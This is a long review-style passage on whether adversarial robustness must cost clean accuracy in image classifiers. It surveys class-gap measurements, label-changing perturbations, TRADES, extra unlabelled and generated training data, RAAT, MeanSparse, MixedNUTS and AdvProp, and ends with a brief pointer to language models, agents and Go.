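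A model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer is smooth. Fitting many training examples smoothly is harder, because the output has to pass through all the right values without steep jumps. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, fitting the examples with a smoother classifier takes more parameters. A network with too few would have to fit the data less closely or be less smooth.

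Such results give a minimum size, but a network that meets it may still not be robust. They also concern smoothness everywhere, whereas robust accuracy requires stable answers only near the images that a network will meet. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the narrow CIFAR-10 network lost more clean accuracy than the wide one, which fits the idea that capacity matters. Two networks are too few to show whether a large enough network would lose none.

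## Is the trade-off unavoidable on real tasks?

Nobody has shown that the trade-off is unavoidable on photographs at the usual limits on how much an attacker can change an image. In the standard datasets, pictures of different classes differ too much for such changes to make them identical, so some classifier labels them all correctly with or without an attack. This doesn't show that anyone can learn such a classifier from the available images. Part of the trade-off also comes from how researchers define robustness, since some changes within the usual limits alter what people see in the picture.

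### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between differently labelled images in four datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which matches the pixel-wise limit on attacks. An attacker can move each image by up to ε, so can make two images identical only if they are no more than 2ε apart.

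| Dataset | Limit ε | 2ε | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The limit of 0.031 is about 8/255. Every gap in the table is larger than 2ε. The ImageNet limit is a third of the 4/255 used on RobustBench, but the gap would still be larger than 2ε at 4/255. Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty examples, such as a house-number image that appears twice in SVHN, once labeled "1" and once labeled "5".

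If the gaps hold for every image that could occur, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Suppose any two images of different classes are more than 2r apart. A classifier can then measure how far an input is from the nearest possible member of each class and pick the closest class. An unaltered dog picture is at distance 0 from the dogs and more than 2r from every other class. After a change of up to r, it is at most r from the dogs and still more than r from every other class, so the classifier still answers "dog". With the CIFAR-10 figures, an altered dog picture is at most 0.031 from the dogs and at least 0.181 from the other classes.

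### Does a gap in the data settle the question?

The proof requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that near-identical images of different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem concerns a problem in which an attacker reverses many weak features at once. The two classes overlap, and the attacker can move an input at least as far as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues also use the measurements to argue that neither condition holds for photographs, so the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

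This argument is weaker than it looks, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test. In the version with 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06. Among 50,000 random examples, even the closest two from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over thirty times 2ε. Yet no classifier for this problem can be both highly accurate and highly robust. With thousands of features, any two random examples are likely to differ a lot in at least one, so a wide gap in a sample is poor evidence that the classes don't overlap.

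Yang and colleagues' measurements with random labels raise a similar doubt. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still twice the 2ε that the argument above needs. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled images too, although nobody could learn to predict the random labels of new images.

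### Can anyone learn such a classifier?

The classifier in the proof requires access to every possible member of every class, whereas a real network has only its training images. To check that ordinary networks are large enough to be both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test set. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, and the SVHN network reached 100.00% and 99.90%. Networks of this size can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on these images. Because the test set was available during training, these scores are not evidence of how the networks would perform on new images.

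Without that access, a CIFAR-10 network of the same design generalised poorly, as Schmidt and colleagues' network had. After adversarial training, it classified about 93% of training images correctly under PGD attack but only 43.5% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after standard training.

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both measures rose, so poor generalisation probably caused part of the original loss of accuracy.

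*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters. It studies networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which makes it easy to compute a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Does adversarial training demand too much?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual objective for adversarial training creates some of the conflict. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the true probabilities can vary gradually between similar images. Suppose one image has a 90% chance of being a dog and a slightly different one has a 70% chance. A perfect model would output exactly those probabilities. Adversarial training on the first image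 penalises the model for outputting 70% for the second, even though "dog" is the best answer for both. The perfect model therefore doesn't have the lowest training loss, and training favours a model whose probabilities change too little between similar images.

Write p(x) for the true class probabilities, q(x) for the model's, and KL for a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In these terms, adversarial training minimises

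average of [ max over allowed δ of KL( p(x), q(x + δ) ) ]

and Pang and colleagues would minimise

average of [ max over allowed δ of KL( p(x + δ), q(x + δ) ) ]

They call the second quantity the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It is zero for a perfect model, because the model's probabilities only have to change in the same way as the true ones.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so developers can't compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if a true distance metric replaces KL, SCORE and the usual loss differ by at most a constant C. C is the largest change in the true probabilities that alterations within the limit can cause, averaged over images. Once the usual loss falls below C, reducing it further raises the minimum possible value of SCORE, so longer training can make the model too smooth.

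One variant of TRADES uses squared error instead of KL divergence in the penalty for predictions that change under attack. With a million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 88.1% clean and 61.5% robust accuracy, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for an earlier method. Much of the gain in clean accuracy came from giving the penalty a weight of 4, since squared error with a weight of 6 reached only 86.6%. The 88.1% is still about eight points below the clean accuracy of a standard network of this design.

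Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the allowed region. Under this assumption, counting right and wrong answers with their new objective, SCORE, gives the usual robust accuracy. They still expect a trade-off when training data are limited.

### Changes that alter the right answer

The assumption that the correct class stays the same fails if the limit is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, the researchers found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the original within the limit. Forty people labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

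At a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 21 of the 100 alterations succeeded, and at 0.4, 37 did. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at 0.4, 88% succeeded. MNIST passes Yang and colleagues' test at a limit of 0.3 because the smallest gap between its classes is 0.737, more than twice the limit. The test misses the images that lie between the classes because the dataset doesn't contain them.

Robust models did worse on these images than a standard network. When a change of 0.3 made people read a digit differently, the standard network's output matched the new reading 33% of the time, and the output of a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Training against larger changes reduced the match rate, and even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than the standard one.

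One model came with a proof that it gives the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that limit, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label, even when the change has made a 3 look like a 5 to people.

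Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. There, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, even after large changes to the image, although it would be a poor predictor for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues found that randomly rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

They also argue that no simple distance can separate harmless changes to an image from those that alter its class. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification task, since one could give any image the label of its nearest labelled example.

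Liu calls a change "relevant" if it alters the true class and "irrelevant" if it doesn't. A test could score the model against the true class of the changed input, so that answering "5" is correct once a 3 has become a 5. Liu notes that this is rarely practical because the true class of a changed input is usually unknown.

### A separate limit for each input

Another response is to let the limit vary from one input to another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, first ask how much accuracy can be lost under a fixed limit. Suppose a share m of inputs lies within distance r of the boundary of the most accurate classifier possible. They prove that any classifier with the lowest robust error at limit r then has a clean error at most m above the lowest possible. If 2% of inputs are that close, such a classifier loses at most two percentage points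 of clean accuracy. But if the limit is even slightly too large, the most accurate and most robust classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating strips.

Some tasks have unpredictable labels. For example, patients with identical scans can have different diseases. The error rate of the best possible classifier is called the Bayes error, and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) uses it to derive upper limits on both clean and robust accuracy. Unpredictable labels don't create a trade-off by themselves, though. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error are equal exactly when at least one classifier with the lowest clean error has no inputs within distance r of its decision boundary.

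An example with four points, classified by height, shows the problem with a fixed limit. On the left, the two classes are at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and on the right, they are at 0.9 and 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies a limit of 0.1 everywhere. But on the right it is only 0.1 from the lower point, while a boundary halfway between the two points would be 0.55 from each.

Chowdhury and Urner instead require a classifier to keep its answer constant around each input only as far as the most accurate classifier does. The most accurate classifier meets this requirement by definition, so robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy. Since nobody knows that classifier's exact boundary, they estimate each limit as up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. In their illustration, this gives limits of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

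Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, study a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. They prove that adding copies altered within these limits to the training data still lets the classifier approach perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided that the labels aren't random. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly proposes regions of varying size that preserve the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

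On photographs, half the distance to the nearest example of a different class would be far too large a limit. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so the limit would be 0.106, or 27/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people on CIFAR-10. A real attacker also has no reason to keep to a smaller limit near the boundary. Varying the limit removes the conflict partly by requiring less protection near the boundary, where protection is hardest.

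### Does higher accuracy have to lower robust accuracy?

Liu's 2026 work includes a theorem that gives conditions both for and against a trade-off. Let A be clean accuracy and S the probability that a given change leaves the prediction the same. If the data and the classifier use every class equally often, Liu's formula is

robust accuracy = A(2S − 1) + (1 − S)

Raising clean accuracy, A, raises robust accuracy when S is above one half but lowers it when S is below one half. Increasing A from 80% to 90% raises robust accuracy from 74% to 82% if S = 0.9, and lowers it from 44% to 42% if S = 0.4.

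Liu states the formula for any number of classes, but it needs stronger conditions. It requires every wrong answer that changes to become right, which is guaranteed only with two classes. It also requires right and wrong answers to change equally often. That may hold for random noise, but an attacker concentrates on the right answers. The formula also doesn't show whether a developer can raise A without lowering S, which is largely what the dispute over the trade-off is about.

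### How robust are people?

Human vision is the natural evidence that a system can be both accurate and robust, because people recognise objects accurately and seem unaffected by most changes that fool networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then classified the originals.

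The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for the model and 85.3% for GPT-4. The attack caused only some of the human errors, because people also misclassified some of the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack accounts for roughly six of the 9.5 points they lost.

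Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong class as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

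Three researchers are a very small sample, and the estimate of 90.5% is not a robust accuracy in the strict sense, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not these people. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite studies in which small changes swayed people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) fooled people with attacks on standard networks, but only when the viewers had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people with small Euclidean changes to detailed ImageNet pictures, and more easily when they built the attack on a robust network. Extra time didn't always help people find the correct class.

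Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can be accurate and much more robust than today's networks, but it isn't evidence that perfect robust accuracy is possible at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast from training experiments also levels off near 90%. If about 7% of CIFAR-10 images can be changed within that limit so that people no longer see the original class, a classifier that agrees with people could approach 100% clean accuracy but only about 93% robust accuracy. To get higher robust accuracy, it would have to keep giving the changed images their original labels, as the certified MNIST model did.

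### Cues that work in only one environment

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the conflict in causal terms. Like Teney and colleagues, they trace it to cues that predict the label in one dataset but fail elsewhere. They argue that a model can predict well across many environments by relying on the causes of an outcome, which should remain informative when the environment changes.

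Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulated hospital records, in which a model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Laboratory results affect readmission, but a measurement artefact does not. The size of the artefact varies between hospitals, as do the policies that affect readmission, so the artefact helps the model predict readmission at hospitals in the training data but misleads it at a new one. To test robustness, they left one hospital out of the training data.

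A model built from the true causal diagram, using only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity, was more accurate than a standard model on ordinary test data and more robust at the unseen hospital. The most robust of the five methods compared used less causal knowledge but trained on more simulated hospitals. The comparison with the standard model favours the causal model, because the standard model didn't receive the hospital's identity. All the results come from one simple simulation whose causes the researchers already knew.

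Binkyte and colleagues define robustness as stable performance under distribution shift and don't test adversarial changes. Their account can be extended to Tsipras and colleagues' problem by treating attacked data as a second environment in which the weak features mislead. But an attacker can alter causes as well as misleading cues. If someone changed the recorded laboratory results in the hospital example, the causal model's predictions would change too. Zhang and colleagues' strips contain no misleading cues, yet a large enough attack still produces a trade-off.

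Binkyte and colleagues' account is more convincing for distribution shift, but even there it resolves the conflict partly by changing the goal. They want developers to optimise accuracy under changes to the environment instead of accuracy on the original data. If a hospital's model stops using a cue that works on the hospital's own patients, it may still become less accurate on those patients.

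## Which methods reduce the loss?

Additional training images have done the most to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 models trained on extra unlabelled or generated images beat earlier robust models on both clean and robust accuracy. Combining a standard network with a robust one recovers more clean accuracy for a small drop in robust accuracy, but takes more computation per image. No method has clearly produced a robust model that matches the clean accuracy of a comparable standard one on the usual benchmarks.

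If the same network is trained on the same data several times, with more emphasis on robustness each time, the resulting pairs of clean and robust accuracy form a curve. Some methods move this curve, so that a model can gain on one measure without losing on the other, while others only choose a point on it and so trade one measure for the other. A method that only chooses a point can appear to move the curve if a paper reports just one point or tests robustness with a weak attack.

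### Choosing a point with TRADES

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, has an explicit setting for the balance between the two measures. Write f(x) for the class probabilities that the network gives image x, and L for the loss. TRADES looks for the weights that minimise

average of [ L(f(x), y) + w × max over allowed δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term, the ordinary loss on the clean image, keeps the clean error low. The second term measures how far the network's output moves under the worst allowed change to the image. It stands in for the boundary error, the other part of the robust error, and lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight w, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. In their example of alternating strips, a very small w leads to the classifier that is always correct on clean inputs,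 and a very large w leads to one that gives the same answer for every input.

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has only one term, which compares the output for the changed image with the correct label. The second term in TRADES compares it with the output for the clean image instead, so that term doesn't use the label. At the clean image the two outputs are identical and the term's gradient is zero, so the attack used during training has no direction to follow. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the attack's first step.

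Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked each with twenty steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

| Weight w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
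| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight w increases, clean accuracy falls more for each point of robust accuracy gained. Raising w from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. In the last step in the table, from 4 to 5, the loss in clean accuracy was three times the gain in robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

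TRADES also seemed to improve the trade-off. With a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at a weight of 6. Mądry and colleagues' model reached 87.30% and 47.04% under the same kind of attack. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy of the TRADES model with a weight of 6 to 53.08%, still well above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model.

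Much of TRADES's advantage came from comparing it with an old baseline. *Robust Alignment* retrained both methods on a WideResNet-28-10 and saved the best version of each network. Ordinary adversarial training reached 87.49% clean accuracy and 50.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%, so it gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy. This looks like a different point on nearly the same trade-off curve.

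### Unlabelled images

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. Labeling examples is expensive, but the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't need labels, and a standard network can supply reasonably accurate ones. Robust self-training uses both facts in three steps.

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
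3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why adversarially training a new network on extra images labelled by a standard network can improve both accuracy and robustness. Most of the labels are right because the standard network is accurate on clean images. By learning these labels, the new network copies the standard network's accuracy over more of the distribution, while the adversarial training makes it robust. In a small regression problem, this procedure had a lower robust error than either standard or adversarial training on the labelled data alone.

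In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy rose more than five points above the best earlier result. To test how much the missing labels matter, they also removed the labels from the extra training set that comes with SVHN. Adding this set raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain with the true labels.

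The CIFAR-10 result has held up under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the model, a WideResNet-28-10, at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those *Robust Alignment* reports for the same architecture trained without extra images. Compared with ordinary adversarial training in that paper, the model gains 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 8.6 in robust accuracy. It is still about six points less accurate on clean images than a standard WideResNet-28-10.

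*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reports a similar finding. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images. With extra uncurated images from the Tiny Images collection, the method beat the previous best CIFAR-10 result by 4%.

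### Generated images and more computation

With generative models, developers no longer need to find extra photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new images that resemble its training set, and can produce as many as a developer wants. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used generated images to train a WideResNet-70-16 that reached about 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

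Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of network on between 5 and 100 million generated images, from seven generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on how closely generated images resemble real ones.

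The study found that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. With good generated images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A network sized by this rule, with 79 million weights, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' network took the same amount of computation to train and has 267 million weights, but it is about one point less robust. The study's largest run, a WideResNet-94-16, produced the model that leads RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training mixed one real image with every seven generated ones. Real images were not essential, since a network trained only on generated images still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

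Reaching the human level of about 90% through further growth alone looks impractical. The best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90%, where their forecast levels off, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024, even with an unlimited supply of perfect generated images. The estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from one type of network on one dataset, so the figure of 3,000 years is very unreliable. Still, it strongly suggests that better training methods or architectures would help more than size alone.

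These projections don't forecast clean accuracy separately. The WideResNet-94-16 improved on Wang and colleagues' model by 3.0 points in robust accuracy but only about 0.4 points in clean accuracy. If that pattern continues, more computation will mainly improve robustness and will only slowly close the remaining gap in clean accuracy with standard networks.

### Weaker attacks on some training images

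Adversarial training normally attacks every image up to the same limit. Some researchers suspect that this is wasteful or harmful for images close to the decision boundary, because protecting them fully forces the boundary into a complicated shape. Others argue that these images matter most and deserve extra weight.

*Robust Alignment* tested this on CIFAR-10. It defined boundary images as those that a network classifies correctly but that an attack of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, can flip. Weakening or removing the attack on these images during training barely changed the final robustness. A weak attack on them gave better clean accuracy than either a full attack or none. Weakening the attack on all the other images removed much of the robustness. Some of the training that lowers clean accuracy therefore adds little protection.

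RAAT, the method built on this finding, uses a reduced attack on boundary images and adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, it makes two randomly altered copies of an image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. The term trains the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This lets the output change gradually as an image changes, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

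The table compares RAAT with four earlier methods on CIFAR-100, all using a ResNet-18. MMA and HAT weaken the attack on images near the decision boundary or give those images less weight, while GAIRAT and MAIL emphasise them. Changes are in percentage points relative to ordinary adversarial training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Change in clean | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
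| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% | – | – |
| MMA (2020) | 60.60% | 18.40% | +4.0 | −6.6 |
| GAIRAT (2021) | 58.43% | 17.54% | +1.9 | −7.5 |
| MAIL (2021) | 60.74% | 22.44% | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| HAT (2022) | 59.19% | 23.75% | +2.6 | −1.3 |
| RAAT (2026) | 58.53% | 25.65% | +2.0 | +0.6 |

RAAT is the only method in the table that improves both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The four earlier methods each gain clean accuracy but lose robust accuracy, and GAIRAT is worse than MAIL and HAT on both measures. The figures for the four earlier methods come from earlier papers with different training details, so small differences between them aren't reliable.

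On a larger network, RAAT's advantage depended on the dataset. With a WideResNet-28-10, it gained 0.8 points of robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point on both. On Tiny ImageNet, it gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 of robust accuracy, more than with the ResNet-18. A version of RAAT built on a stronger existing method gave the paper's best results for a small network without extra data. On CIFAR-100, it reached 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy, about half a point more on each than RPAT, the best 2025 method in the comparison. According to Bunzel, a network of this design (PreActResNet-18) is 72.92% accurate with standard training, so the best recent method of this kind still leaves a loss of 16 points of clean accuracy.

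### Changing a network that is already robust

Developers can also try to improve a robust network by changing how it processes an image. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) does this without further training. Each layer of a network produces thousands of numbers, grouped into channels. MeanSparse calculates the mean and standard deviation of every channel over the training set. When the network is in use, it replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

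MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.05 points. On ImageNet, it raised the robust accuracy of a Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.06 points.

The CIFAR-10 gain did not hold up under stronger attacks. Replacing values with a constant blocks the gradient, and Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain some of the improvement. They reported that an attack they designed for the method lowered robust accuracy only slightly. But the later adapted attacks on RobustBench cut the scores of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models to slightly below AutoAttack's scores for the originals.

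*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents A3, a newer method of this type in which developers add a component to a network before adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with A3 was 4.99% more accurate under a combination of attacks than the same network without it. Clean accuracy fell modestly, which the paper describes as a common trade-off. A3 had the best AutoAttack scores among the add-on defences compared, but the results don't show that it reduces the loss of clean accuracy relative to standard training.

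### Combining a standard and a robust network

A system can use separate networks for accuracy and robustness. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a standard network that is very accurate on clean images with a robust one. Choosing which network to rely on is difficult because the system isn't told whether somebody has attacked the image.

One method relies on the robust network's confidence, measured by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Robust networks tend to have a large margin when they are right and a small one when they are wrong. This holds even when the right answers are for attacked images and the wrong ones for clean images. Standard networks lack this property, and an attack can make them extremely confident in a wrong answer.

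MixedNUTS therefore ignores the standard network's confidence and uses only its chosen class. The combined score for each class is

(1 − α) × [1 if the standard network chose this class, otherwise 0] + α × (robust network's probability)

On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986. Suppose the robust network gives "wolf" a probability of 40.5% and "fox" 40.0%, and the standard network chooses "fox". The score for "wolf" is 0.986 × 0.405 = 0.399, and the score for "fox" is 0.014 + 0.986 × 0.400 = 0.408, so the answer is "fox". If the robust network had given "wolf" 60% and "fox" 20%, the answer would have been "wolf". In general, the standard network can change the robust network's answer only when the robust network's probabilities for their two choices differ by less than (1 − α)/α, or about 1.4 percentage points here.

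Before mixing, a formula with three adjustable numbers changes the robust network's scores so that small margins shrink and large ones grow. A search on a small set of images picks these numbers and α. The search maximizes how many of the robust network's mistakes the standard network can correct, while ensuring that at least 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet) keep a margin too large for the standard network to overrule. Neither network needs retraining.

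| Dataset and system | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust network | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 98.50% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151 |
| CIFAR-100, robust network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 78 |
| CIFAR-100, standard network | 91.38% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 108 |
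| ImageNet, robust network | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68 |
| ImageNet, standard network | 86.18% | 0% | 69 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 137 |

The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where the system gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.9 points and lost 1.4. Every image passes through both networks, so the computation per image rises by 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet. The system also stores both sets of weights, about 500 million for CIFAR-10 instead of 267 million.

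Part of the gain comes from the standard networks' extra pretraining data, so comparing the mixture with the robust network alone doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained normally and the other with TRADES. Varying the balance between the two networks gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than training with different TRADES weights. A single TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than the smaller TRADES network, although they suspect that its training schedule didn't suit its size.

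Bai and colleagues measured robustness with attacks designed for this system. The system uses only the standard network's chosen class, which removes that network's gradient and would make the system look more robust than it is under an ordinary attack. They therefore gave the attacker a smooth substitute for the system and access to the robust network's original scores. Without access to those scores, the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% instead of 41.80%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, found no further failures after the attack with both aids. This is good evidence that the robustness figures are roughly right, though MeanSparse shows why attacks by independent researchers matter too.

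### When adversarial examples raise accuracy

Adversarial examples can also make a model more accurate on clean images if the training handles them separately. Xie, Tan and colleagues showed this with a method called AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network by their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so shared statistics suit neither. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind of image but trains the same main weights on both. After training, the network uses only the statistics for clean images.

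AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong standard network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also improved results by 6.5 points on a benchmark of common corruptions and by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs. None of these tests use attacked images, so stronger attacks can't overturn the gains, but the gains also aren't evidence of robust accuracy. AdvProp modestly improves clean accuracy but gives up most of the purpose of adversarial training.

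Robust networks can also be better starting points for new tasks. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and adapts it to a smaller one by retraining either the last layer or the whole network. Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on twelve smaller image datasets. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, but with both methods of adaptation they were usually more accurate on the new tasks.

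The amount of robustness that helped most depended on the task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have very small images, benefited from networks trained against large Euclidean changes, while most other datasets benefited from networks trained against smaller ones. A ResNet-50 trained against changes of up to 3 had an ImageNet accuracy of only about 63%, against 76% for a standard one, so a developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected it. Salman and colleagues adapted the networks with ordinary training and then measured their accuracy on clean images. Their results support using adversarial training for the features it produces, even when no attack is likely. A developer who also needs robustness on the new task would have to train and test for it there.

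## Does the pattern hold for language models, agents and game-playing systems?

The pattern holds in part. Language models and game-playing programs can perform very well on average and still fail when somebody rewords a request or searches for a weakness. There is less evidence than for image classifiers that gaining robustness reduces accuracy, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite. Newer AI agents are mostly more accurate and slightly more robust, and giving a language model more time to reason often improves both. The clearest loss is in the board game Go, where a program that practised heavily against exploitative opponents became weaker in ordinary games.

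### What replaces classes and pixels

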